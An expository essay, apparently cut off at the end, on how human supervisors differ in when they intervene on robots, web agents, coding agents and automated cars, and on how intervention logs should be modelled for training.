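# Learning from human interventions when supervisors differ in how much error they tolerate

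## What an intervention records

In learning from interventions, a human supervisor watches a robot or software agent at work and stops it, corrects it or takes over the controls when it behaves badly. The system then learns from the record of those interventions. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, discusses this method alongside learning from demonstrations of a task and from people's judgments of how well the machine performed it. Intervening takes less work than giving a full demonstration because the supervisor acts only when something is going wrong. Interventions also happen in situations that the machine's own mistakes lead to, which a skilled person giving a demonstration rarely encounters.

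Supervisors differ in how much error they tolerate. One safety driver takes the wheel when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, while another waits until it has crossed the line. The training data record both moments in the same way, as interventions. Anyone who trains on such data, or judges a system trained on it, has to work out how much the interventions reflect the driving rather than the supervisor.

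*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person watching will probably grab the controls. If the jar is plastic, the person is less likely to do so, even though the arm moves in exactly the same way, because a plastic jar survives the fall. The arm's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its next movement. Grabbing the controls is an intervention. Watching and letting the arm carry on is a non-intervention, which is also a choice. At every time step, Korkmaz and Bıyık log the situation, the robot's action, the human's action if there was one, and the situation that followed. They don't log the supervisor's reason, so a period without interventions looks the same whether the arm was moving well or the supervisor didn't mind a fall.

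### Where the method came from

Three early papers, published from 2017 to 2020, set the pattern. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch every frame of an Atari video game for the first 4.5 hours of a program's training and block any catastrophic action. The overseer decided what counted as catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances, and let merely poor actions through. In their example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. A second network then learned to imitate the blocking decisions and replaced the human overseer. Two of the authors did the overseeing, so the network learned from what they chose to block in practice.

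*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to driving. The name stands for "human-gated DAgger", after an older algorithm in which an expert supplies the right action for states the learner visits, often without being able to steer. In *HG-DAgger*, the expert could take uninterrupted control from the policy by turning the steering wheel and hand it back by pressing a button. The paper describes the expert as taking over when the car leaves a "permitted set", the states that this expert judges safe. Only the expert's actions during takeovers became new training examples.

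In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues also learned from the periods when the expert did not intervene. They assumed that the robot's behaviour is "good enough" as long as the expert leaves it alone, which they expressed as a cost score at or below a threshold B. They modelled a single expert and left differences between experts to future work.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes using human takeovers from several robots to train one shared policy for a task. A flag on every frame records whether the policy or a human chose the action, but not which human. In robot-gated methods, a learned component decides when to call for help, as the survey *No Free Checker* (2026) explains. But *UniIntervene++* (2026) finds that existing human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning systems generally still rely on the operator to watch the robot and decide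 when to intervene.

### The threshold model

Kelly's permitted set and Spencer's B are both hard lines: on one side the expert always acts, on the other never. Real supervisors waver. A model that allows for this gives supervisor i a probability of stepping in:

P(supervisor i steps in) = Φ((L − θ_i) / σ_i)

L is the shared cost, meaning how bad the behaviour is on a scale that all supervisors are assumed to share. For the arm, it combines the chance of knocking the jar over with the harm if that happens. It has to be a forecast because the supervisor decides before seeing the robot's next action. θ_i is the person's threshold, the level of shared cost at which they step in; a strict supervisor has a low threshold and a lenient one a high threshold. σ_i is the noise, or how much the same person's judgement varies from one occasion to the next. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of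 the standard normal curve, which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 0.50, 1 becomes 0.84, 2 becomes 0.98 and −1 becomes 0.16. The formula takes how far the shared cost lies above the person's threshold, measured in units of σ_i, and converts it into the chance of an intervention, which is one half when the cost equals the threshold.

Suppose the arm has a one in five chance of hitting the jar. A broken glass jar counts as 10 units of harm and a fallen plastic one as 2.5, so L is 2 for the glass and 0.5 for the plastic. Two supervisors watch, both with σ = 0.5.

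| Supervisor | Chance of stepping in, glass jar (L = 2) | Chance of stepping in, plastic jar (L = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (θ = 1) | 98% | 16% |
| Lenient (θ = 2) | 50% | 0.1% |

Both supervisors agree that the glass jar is worse than the plastic one, and by how much, but their logs look quite different. With more noise (σ = 2), the strict supervisor's intervention rates for the two jars would be closer together, at 69% for glass and 40% for plastic. As σ approaches zero, the curve becomes a step and the model reduces to the hard threshold of the earlier papers.

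Spencer and colleagues remark that the exact value of B is irrelevant, and they set it to zero. This is right for one expert, because adding the same amount to every cost and to the threshold changes no decision. When two supervisors have different thresholds, either threshold can be set to zero, but not both, because the difference between them (one unit in the table) remains in the data however the scale is shifted.

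The formula has some support from real people. Korkmaz and Bıyık apply the same function Φ to the value of what the human would do, minus the value the human expects from the robot, minus a constant c for the effort of stepping in. Ten people supervised a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole, and they intervened at a rate of around 30–40%. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always guesses "no intervention" and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This is decent evidence for the shape of the curve but little evidence about personal thresholds, because Korkmaz and Bıyık set c and the noise by hand for each task, with no separate value for each person.

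L need not refer to a single instant either. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) sums the cost over a window of recent steps, 30 in its example, and has the expert intervene when the sum passes the threshold. A slow drift can then trigger an intervention even if no single step would.

### What feeds a threshold

A supervisor's threshold for intervening depends on the equipment as well as on the supervisor's character. The reasoning is ordinary expected-value analysis, which weighs the benefits and harms of right and wrong responses by how likely a failure is. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies this kind of analysis to the question of whether a person or a machine should detect a fault.

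Say that stepping in costs supervisor i an amount c_i. This covers the effort of reaching the controls, the interrupted work and the time the task loses. Say also that the person weights harm by w_i, so that a careful person has a large w_i. Leaving the robot alone then costs w_i·L in that person's eyes, and stepping in costs c_i. The person acts when

w_i·L > c_i, which is the same as L > c_i / w_i.

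The threshold is therefore θ_i = c_i / w_i.

A casual supervisor with an easy override (c = 1, w = 1) has a threshold of 1. A careful supervisor who minds harm five times as much but has to cross the room to reach the stop button (c = 5, w = 5) also has a threshold of 1, so we can't tell the two apart by their thresholds alone.

The two supervisors behave differently once they swap places. With the easy override, the careful supervisor has a threshold of 1/5 = 0.2 and will usually step in even for the plastic jar. The casual one, now with the button across the room, has a threshold of 5 and doesn't step in for the glass jar. An estimate of θ = 1 for both, fitted before the swap, would now be too high by a factor of five for the careful supervisor and too low by the same factor for the casual one.

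Noise in the two people's decisions might help tell them apart, but it is not a reliable guide. If both waver equally in weighing w·L against c, the careful person's wavering is five times smaller when measured in L, so that person's probability of intervening rises more steeply with L. But people may also differ in how much they waver, so a steep curve could equally come from a casual person who pays close attention.

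The derivation assumes that stepping in prevents the harm, which is often untrue. Zhu and colleagues saw human experts take control too late to stop a crash. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely supervised simulated ones on three tasks, and a reference measure of action quality rated the human's action above the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. A correction that scores badly at one step may still avert a larger failure, so these figures don't directly count failed rescues, but they are a reason not to assume full prevention. If a supervisor expects to prevent only a fraction q of the harm, the condition becomes w_i·q·L > c_i and the threshold rises to c_i / (q·w_i). With c = w = 1 and q = 0.5, it doubles from 1 to 2. A supervisor who doubts their own skill at the controls will therefore look lenient in the data.

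### What silence means

Most of a supervision log records no intervention, and those stretches are data too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the formal argument. A person with an off switch can press it, which keeps the robot where it is for the rest of the run, or do nothing, which lets it continue. The paper makes the probability of each option grow exponentially with the reward of what follows, so the chance of pressing depends only on how much better stopping is than continuing. This gives an S-shaped curve much like Φ. The formula includes no penalty for pressing the switch, so the person is equally likely to press it or do nothing when stopping and continuing are equally good. Adding a penalty moves that point, which brings back the threshold c_i / w_i.

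When a supervisor does not intervene, the robot's error was probably below that supervisor's threshold. The behaviour may still have been poor, or different from what the supervisor would have done. Spencer and colleagues state that a robot inside the good-enough region may choose actions that differ from the expert's.

How much we can learn from a supervisor's silence or intervention depends on how strict that supervisor is. Suppose an arm's approach to a jar is equally likely to be dangerous (L = 2) or nearly harmless (L = 0.5). If the strict supervisor from the table watches and does nothing, the chance that the approach was dangerous falls from 50% to about 3%. If the lenient supervisor does nothing, it falls only to 33%. An intervention by the strict supervisor raises the chance from 50% to 86%, and one by the lenient supervisor raises it to more than 99%. A strict supervisor's silence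 and a lenient supervisor's intervention are therefore the more informative events, but they can't be identified in a log that doesn't record who was supervising.

When people teach with praise and blame, the meaning of their silence also depends on the person. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted 227 online training sessions by which actions the trainers responded to. In 125 sessions, the trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and let mistakes pass without comment, so their silence meant disapproval. In 93, they usually responded to both. In only 6 did they punish mistakes and stay silent about correct actions, and in the remaining 3 they rarely responded at all. A supervisor who has only a stop button has to work like the trainers in those 6 sessions, so their silence leans towards approval. But the equipment imposes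 that style, and few of the trainers chose it when they were free to praise.

Supervisors may also hold off intervening after they have noticed bad behaviour. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) waited 10–20 seconds after a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Zhu and colleagues saw the same habit in their own data collection, along with occasions when the expert failed to react in time. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that their model does not account for this kind of waiting, since it uses only the current state. A training method that labels every second before the takeover "good enough" will mislabel the time the robot spent stuck against the wall.

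### Which part to learn

A designer with such a log must decide which part of it the system should learn. The most direct choice is to train the system to avoid interventions, but it then adopts the threshold of whoever was supervising. It may also fail to learn the task, because a stop shows that a behaviour was unacceptable without showing what to do instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lunar lander and a supervisor who stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid every stop by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and a method that optimised only for avoiding stops learned to stay away.

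Copying what supervisors do once they have control fills that gap, but the examples start at each person's own threshold, and the *Q-OIL* figures suggest that many of the copied actions would be no better than the robot's own. The remaining option is to estimate the shared cost L, remove the effect of individual thresholds, and set the system's tolerance deliberately. This option requires the most informative data. When a supervisor lets the arm knock a plastic jar to the floor, the fall may have been harmless, the supervisor may have been lenient, or the button may have been out of reach. Only the first explanation is about jars, so only that one should affect how the arm behaves in another kitchen.

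## How much supervisors differ

A supervisor who intervenes often may be strict, or may have been watching a worse robot. Researchers have to show several people the same behaviour to tell which is true. One experiment from 2026 did this, but most of the other evidence comes from people who each watched different behaviour.

### Identical runs, different people

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people supervised a simulated robot on tracks as it explored four tunnels. The researchers had recorded the robot's runs beforehand, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. To intervene, a participant placed a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. This ended the run, so each person could intervene only once per tunnel. The researchers made the robot fail at a particular place in each tunnel, and they timed interventions relative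 to when it had been stuck there for ten seconds.

They then sorted the participants by self-reported experience into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups. The effect size, measured as partial eta squared, was 0.10 for experience and 0.31 for the tunnel. Partial eta squared is the variation a factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so the tunnel accounted for about four times as much of the variation in timing as experience did.

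A little over 60% of the variation was between people in the same experience group who were watching the same tunnel. This corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 110 seconds, if the analysis uses the same unit as the paper's plot. Some of this variation must come from differences in people's thresholds (θ) and some from noise in their decisions (σ), but the published analysis does not separate the two.

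The evidence that novices act earlier is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis seems to treat each person's four runs as if four different people had done them. The 27 people did four runs each, or 108 in total, and the analysis estimates an average for each of 12 combinations of tunnel and group. That leaves 96 independent pieces of information for measuring random variation, which matches the error degrees of freedom the paper reports. A comparison between groups should instead rest on 24, which is 27 people minus three group averages.

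How much this matters depends on how consistent people are. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs by the same person, after allowing for tunnel and group. The paper's test statistic for experience, F = 5.35, compares the differences between groups with the random variation. Correcting for repeated runs divides F by 1 + 3ρ. With 24 degrees of freedom, the corrected F must exceed 3.40 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires ρ to be below about 0.19. If supervisors have stable personal thresholds, ρ should be higher than that, and the difference between novices and the rest would not be significant.

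The study also had only five experienced operators, though the researchers included everyone they could find. They report that novices varied less in their timing than the others, but the difference was not significant on Levene's test, which checks whether groups differ in their spread. The pattern therefore describes these 11 novices and may not hold for novices in general.

An early intervention indicates a low threshold only if the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse, and in one tunnel environment it did not. The robot ran without serious trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and the robot covered more ground when nobody intervened.

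Operators who intervened early did not necessarily intervene well. The researchers ran the simulation forward from each intervention to see how much of the tunnel the robot went on to explore. After a novice intervened, the robot explored about as much as it would have alone. It explored more after an intermediate or experienced operator intervened.

### The same tasks, different runs

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a web agent, a language model that operates a browser. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 recorded tasks from 20 people. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a return flight within a budget, and ten of their own choosing. The agent highlighted each step it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

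For each user, the researchers calculated four numbers:

- the number of interventions divided by all steps taken;
- the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps;
- how far into the task the human steps came, on average;
- the share of interventions after which the user gave control back to the agent.

A clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted the 20 users into four groups with similar numbers.

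| Group | How often they stepped in | When | Gave control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |
| Hands-off | Never | – | – |

The paper first describes hands-off users as people who "rarely intervene", but it later drops the group from its prediction experiments because it contained no interventions. Nothing these users saw made them intervene, but that doesn't show how high their thresholds were or that they would never intervene. At the dataset's average task length, one user watched about 130 agent steps. Someone who intervenes at 1% of steps has a 27% chance of not intervening in 130 steps, and someone who intervenes at 2% of steps has a 7% chance.

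The four groups are convenient but may not be natural types. K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, and these four average five people each. The groups also differ less in how readily they intervene than their names suggest. In the data for the group-specific predictors, takeover users intervened at 11 of 131 steps (8%) and hands-on users at 37 of 296 (13%). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. These two groups differ more clearly in whether they give control back, which has little to do with how much error they tolerate before taking it.

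Giving everyone the same ten tasks controls for difficulty, but the agent can still behave differently each time. One user may have watched it find the flight directly while another watched it get stuck in a drop-down menu. Participants could also attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. A user who submitted only their smoothest attempts would look more lenient than one who submitted their first.

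Intervention in the dataset varied with the task. The same 20 people had an intervention intensity of 21.6% on set tasks and 16.1% on tasks they chose themselves. The absolute level is less certain, because Guo and colleagues count 1,476 human steps in total, or 3.7 per task, but report averages of 1.6 per set task and 0.9 per self-chosen task.

### Operators who each train their own robot

Supervisors' interventions also change what they will see next, because the robot learns from those interventions. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, tested a system in which a robot's policy trains on an operator's corrections and the operator then supervises the new version. Three operators with different amounts of experience each supervised three rounds of 25 attempts by a robot arm to hang a mug on a rack, for a total of 225 attempts.

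Each reported figure is the cumulative share of time steps in which the operator had control, so the figure for round 3 covers all three rounds. If every round had the same number of time steps, we can work out the average for rounds 2 and 3 alone by tripling the round 3 figure, subtracting the round 1 figure, and halving the result.

| Operator | Round 1 | Rounds 1–3 together | Rounds 2 and 3 alone (calculated) |
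|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | about 10% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | about 13% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | about 14% |

In round 1, operator B had control for twice as much of the time as the others. Afterwards, B seems to have intervened slightly less than C. Perhaps B's many early corrections produced a better policy, or perhaps B became more tolerant or quicker at the controls. We can't tell which from the data, because from round 2 each operator supervised a different policy.

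Round 1 is the fairest comparison, assuming that all three operators began with the same policy. Even then, the share of time an operator spends in control depends on both how readily they take over and how long they keep control. Two operators with the same threshold will have different shares if one needs five seconds to straighten a mug and the other needs ten. Counting attempts that needed a takeover avoids some of this problem. By the end, 40–55% of attempts had needed no takeover, depending on the operator, so 45–60% had needed at least one. The highest of these takeover rates is 1.3 times the lowest, whereas the highest cumulative share of time is 1.7 times the lowest. Longer or repeated takeovers within an attempt therefore probably explain part of the gap between operators.

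### Interruptions of a coding agent

Usage data from a commercial product cover far more people, but under much less controlled conditions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. New users, with around 10 sessions of experience, interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn starts when the agent begins work and lasts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

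Experienced users also made more use of full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking first. People with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users therefore look more lenient by this measure, even though they look stricter by the other.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every action, so a new user can refuse a command before it runs and rarely needs to interrupt. Once the same user turns on auto-approval, interrupting is the only way to stop that command. The interruption rate therefore rises even though the user objects to the same things as before.

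Comparisons of how often users interrupt should also account for the length of a turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one instruction led to about 5 actions in sessions with novices and about 12 in sessions with experts. Expertise there means knowledge of the task rather than time spent using the product, but the figures can illustrate the effect of longer turns. Suppose a new user's turns have 5 actions and an experienced user's have 12, and that for each user the chance of an interruption is the same at every action within a turn. If the new user interrupted 5% of turns and the experienced user 9%, the experienced user would still interrupt less often per action, at 0.8% compared with 1.0%.

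Many interruptions also have little to do with bad behaviour. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the most common kind, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. A model that treats every interruption as a sign of high shared cost would be wrong about at least these last three kinds, which together make up about a fifth of the total.

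Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who reach 750 sessions are probably not typical of those who start. Among the company's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The agent's improvement could explain that fall without any change in how much error the staff tolerated. All these figures are averages, so they don't show how much users with the same experience differ.

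### Takeover times in driving

Researchers often quote a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds for the time drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The range comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. It covers 520 averages, each for a group of drivers in one experimental condition. Individual drivers could have taken much longer, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, describe the range as covering 520 takeovers, which makes it sound like a range of individual responses.

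Most of that range reflects the situation. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Individual times in that condition had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average took about 29 seconds. In another experiment, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. In general, groups that took longer on average also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

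Comparisons within studies show a similar pattern. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had more time available and 1.33 seconds longer when they were holding a device. They were one second faster the second time. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

These times are weak evidence of tolerance, because the driver usually didn't choose whether to take over. In 486 of the 520 conditions the car prompted the driver to take over, and in the other 34 a critical event on the road made a takeover necessary. The analysis excluded voluntary takeovers. It mainly measures how fast people can get back to driving. That is still useful for interpreting an intervention log, since a slow driver's takeover will appear later in the log than that of a faster driver with the same threshold.

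### California's disengagement reports

Companies testing self-driving cars in California used to report takeovers that the test driver chose to make. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode, either because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. This definition left room for companies to judge differently what safe operation required.

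Suppose two companies test identical software and their cars meet the same 100 doubtful moments. In 60 of these the shared cost L is 0.5, in 30 it is 1.5 and in 10 it is 2.5. One company trains its drivers to take over when L exceeds 1 and reports 40 disengagements. The other sets the limit at 2 and reports 10. Judged by these counts, the second system would seem four times as good as the first.

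The state dropped this measure when the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV explained the change by citing "overreporting of routine, non-safety-related deactivations". It also described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the wording of the old definition was narrower. Companies that followed the DMV's reading would have reported more disengagements than those that followed the text.

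Under California's new rules, a takeover counts only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

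This removes much of the influence of drivers' thresholds, but some remains. If five of the ten worst moments in the example came from malfunctions, both companies would now report five takeovers. But if a malfunction caused one of the moments with L = 1.5, only the stricter company's driver would take over, so only that company would report it.

### What only identical situations can show

Apart from the tunnel experiment, these sources don't show how much of the difference between supervisors comes from exposure, meaning which situations each person watched and how often. Exposure can completely hide a difference in thresholds. For example, the strict and lenient supervisors of the robot arm have thresholds of 1 and 2, both with noise of 0.5. The strict one watches a good robot, which makes a dangerous approach to the jar (L = 2) in 10% of runs and a nearly harmless one (L = 0.5) in the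 rest. The lenient one watches a worse robot, which makes a dangerous approach in 48% of runs. Both supervisors step in during 24% of runs, so they look equally strict in the logs. If both watched the same recorded runs, half of them dangerous, the strict supervisor would step in during 57% and the lenient one during 25%.

The existing studies therefore give good reason to think that people step in at different points, even when they watch the same behaviour. They don't measure how far apart people's thresholds are, because none of them rates the behaviour on a common scale of harm. A novice who steps in a minute earlier might be letting much less harm pass or only slightly less.

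One viewing of each run is also not enough to show whether someone who steps in early is strict or was just unusually jumpy on that occasion. Researchers would have to test the same person repeatedly, with the same clips or with several whose severity they know. The tunnel recordings allow a rough check, because every participant watched all four. If the same people stepped in early in every tunnel, that would suggest a lasting personal difference, but the paper reports only how the groups compared.

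## What else decides when someone steps in

A supervisor who watches the same recorded runs several times and steps in late every time is unlikely to be doing so by chance, but they don't necessarily tolerate more error than other people. They may see less danger in the robot's motion, expect the robot to correct itself, react slowly, or doubt that they could do better at the controls. Intervention times alone aren't enough to identify the cause, which matters for training. If a supervisor was merely slow, the robot should not learn that its behaviour in the seconds before the takeover was acceptable.

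### How evidence adds up to a decision

Psychologists use evidence-accumulation models to break a response time into parts. A driver watching an automated car drift towards a barrier starts with no evidence that action is needed, then accumulates it moment by moment as the barrier gets closer. The evidence is noisy, so the total fluctuates, but it rises faster when the danger is obvious. Once the total reaches a boundary, the driver decides to act, and then needs a little longer to move.

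The standard equation for the change in the total, D, over a short time dt is

dD = v dt + s dW

The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and s dW is a random nudge whose typical size depends on s. The driver acts when D reaches the boundary a. The non-decision time, T, covers taking in the scene at the start and moving at the end. With one boundary and D starting at zero, the average response time is a/v + T and its standard deviation is √(a·s²/v³). The table compares four drivers, all with s = 0.5.

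| Driver | Boundary a | Drift v | Non-decision time T | Average response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 1 | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.71 s |
| Wants more evidence | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | 0.87 s |
| Gathers evidence slowly | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | 1.30 s |
| Slow to move | 2 | 1 | 1.5 s | 3.5 s | 0.71 s |

The last three drivers are all one second late on average, but only one of them has a higher boundary. The spread of their response times differs, so researchers can separate the causes with enough data. Distinguishing a standard deviation of 0.71 from one of 0.87 takes about a hundred takeovers from each driver.

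*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to braking, steering, crossing and similar decisions in traffic. It excluded takeovers from automation. In several comparisons, accumulated evidence described people's timing better than a fixed delay or a threshold on the evidence at a single moment. However, accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds of model, and 23 of the 28 publications had at least one of the reviewers as a co-author. Most of the studies that estimated parameters pooled their participants, so they provide little information about how individuals differ.

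A supervisor who has just seen the robot fail may start with some evidence for stepping in. Bontje and colleagues point out that a model with one boundary can't distinguish a higher starting point from a lower boundary, because only the distance between them affects the response time. A distrustful supervisor and a strict one can therefore produce identical data, and collecting more of it won't tell them apart. *Modeling Drivers’ Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020) gives an example of a similar difficulty. Different combinations of its model's parameters led to similar predictions of when drivers would take over and whether they would brake or steer.

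### Taking a driver's takeover apart

Sheng, Wu and colleagues, in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, applied an accumulation model to 64 drivers in a simulator. Half were novices who had held a licence for less than a year, and half had at least three years' experience. After about three minutes of automated driving, a tone sounded 150 metres before roadworks, and the driver had to take over. Each driver did this eight times, once for each combination of speed (40 or 100 km/h), day or night, and streetlight spacing (two levels). Closely spaced lights make the scenery seem to pass faster.

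The researchers also told half of each group that the system had needed two human interventions in 1,000 km of testing, and the other half that it had needed nine, although everyone supervised the same system.

They measured the perception of risk separately, with a 27-item questionnaire. About 73% of the variation in perceived risk was between drivers, and experienced drivers rated the risk 0.57 standard deviations lower than novices. The accumulation model then divided takeover times into three parts:

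- Speed, lighting and streetlights affected the drift. Evidence built up faster at high speed and with closely spaced lights.
- Experience affected the boundary, which started about 7% higher for experienced drivers. For everyone, the boundary fell as time passed, to about half its starting height after three seconds.
- The briefing affected the non-decision time, which was 0.34 seconds longer for drivers who believed the system was reliable.

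Sheng and colleagues decided in advance which part of the model each factor would affect. The only alternative they tested let every factor affect the drift, which increased the average prediction error from 0.076 to 0.216 seconds. They did not test whether experience might affect the drift while the other factors stayed where they were. Their questionnaire makes that plausible, since drivers who perceive less risk may gather evidence of danger more slowly. The effect of speed is also ambiguous. Drivers had 5.4 seconds to reach the roadworks at 100 km/h, compared with 13.5 seconds at 40 km/h, so they may have acted sooner because they were willing to act on less evidence.

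The size of the errors is also puzzling. A version of the model with none of the five factors, which predicts the same time for every takeover, had an average error of 0.251 seconds, but three machine-learning models that used all five had errors of about 0.71 seconds. Even a poor model should do nearly as well as a constant guess, so the two sets of errors are probably not comparable.

The tone told drivers to take over, so they chose when to respond, not whether the car's behaviour was acceptable. The boundary in this experiment is therefore not quite a tolerance for bad driving either. The experiment is useful here mainly for showing how many parts a single takeover time can contain. Eight takeovers per driver are too few to measure all of those parts reliably for each person.

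### Seeing less danger

A supervisor may step in late because the danger looks small to them. To measure this, researchers need an estimate of the danger that doesn't depend on the person's response. Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, calculated one from the road layout and the car's motion. They gave each part of the scene a cost, such as 500 for leaving the road and 5,000 for hitting a parked car. They multiplied each cost by a number representing the driver's belief that the car would end up there, and added the results. This is a practical attempt to measure the shared cost L.

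Eight Nissan test drivers then rode around a test track in an automated car for twelve laps each, commenting aloud and taking over whenever they wanted. The calculated risk followed their perceived risk closely in curves (r² = 0.98) and less closely beside a parked car (r² = 0.59).

Kolekar and colleagues counted a stretch of track as risky if the driver expressed concern or took over. Separating these two responses would be better for measuring tolerance. A driver who says the car is too close to the kerb but doesn't take over has noticed the danger and accepted it, whereas one who says nothing may not have noticed it. They also used the same settings for all eight drivers, so their calculation can't show which drivers perceived less risk.

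Without spoken comments, a log can still help distinguish poor perception from a high threshold. A supervisor who perceives danger poorly should step in late mainly where it is hard to see, such as at night or behind an obstruction, while one with a high threshold should also be late when the danger is obvious.

### Expecting the system to cope

Some people see the danger and still expect the system to deal with it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits or reminded drivers to supervise. These drivers probably didn't realise they had to act, although in a log they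 would look extremely tolerant of error. If they didn't realise, their lateness should largely disappear once they have seen the system fail, whereas lateness caused by a high tolerance for error should remain.

Trust can also build up from a system's record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people and a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 placements and could grab the arm to guide it elsewhere. A competent robot headed for the right hole in 75% of trials and an incompetent one in 25%. The researchers also varied how legible the motion was, meaning how early an observer can tell where the robot is going. Legible motion exaggerates the direction of the goal, predictable motion takes an efficient path, and illegible motion first heads towards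 the wrong places.

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the competent robot and correct it later. When the motion was legible, people corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16% of its path left, and the incompetent one after 14.8 seconds, with 4% left. The pattern was similar for predictable motion. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The effort of making corrections may also explain the difference, because the incompetent robot needed correcting three times as often. The researchers found no clear evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections.

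The evidence on timing is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the analysis treated about 1,950 corrections as independent when each person made about 32. If corrections by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the test statistics should be roughly seven times smaller. The result for the remaining path would still be significant, and the result for seconds would be borderline. The result for a third measure, how far the motion diverged from the correct goal, would no longer be significant.

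The paper also reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's mistakes and only 2.8% of the competent robot's. These figures don't fit its other results. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 trials and success in 16, and people left nearly all the successful ones alone. If they had missed 11.3% of the 48 failures, about 5 of the 21 trials they left alone, or 26%, would have been failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the competent robot, the share should be about 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%.

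If the paper has swapped the labels of the two measures, people missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, as the trust hypothesis predicted. The experiment is good evidence that a robot's record affects how people supervise it, but it is unclear which robot's failures people miss more often. An estimate of someone's threshold from one robot may not apply to a better or worse one.

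### Waiting for progress

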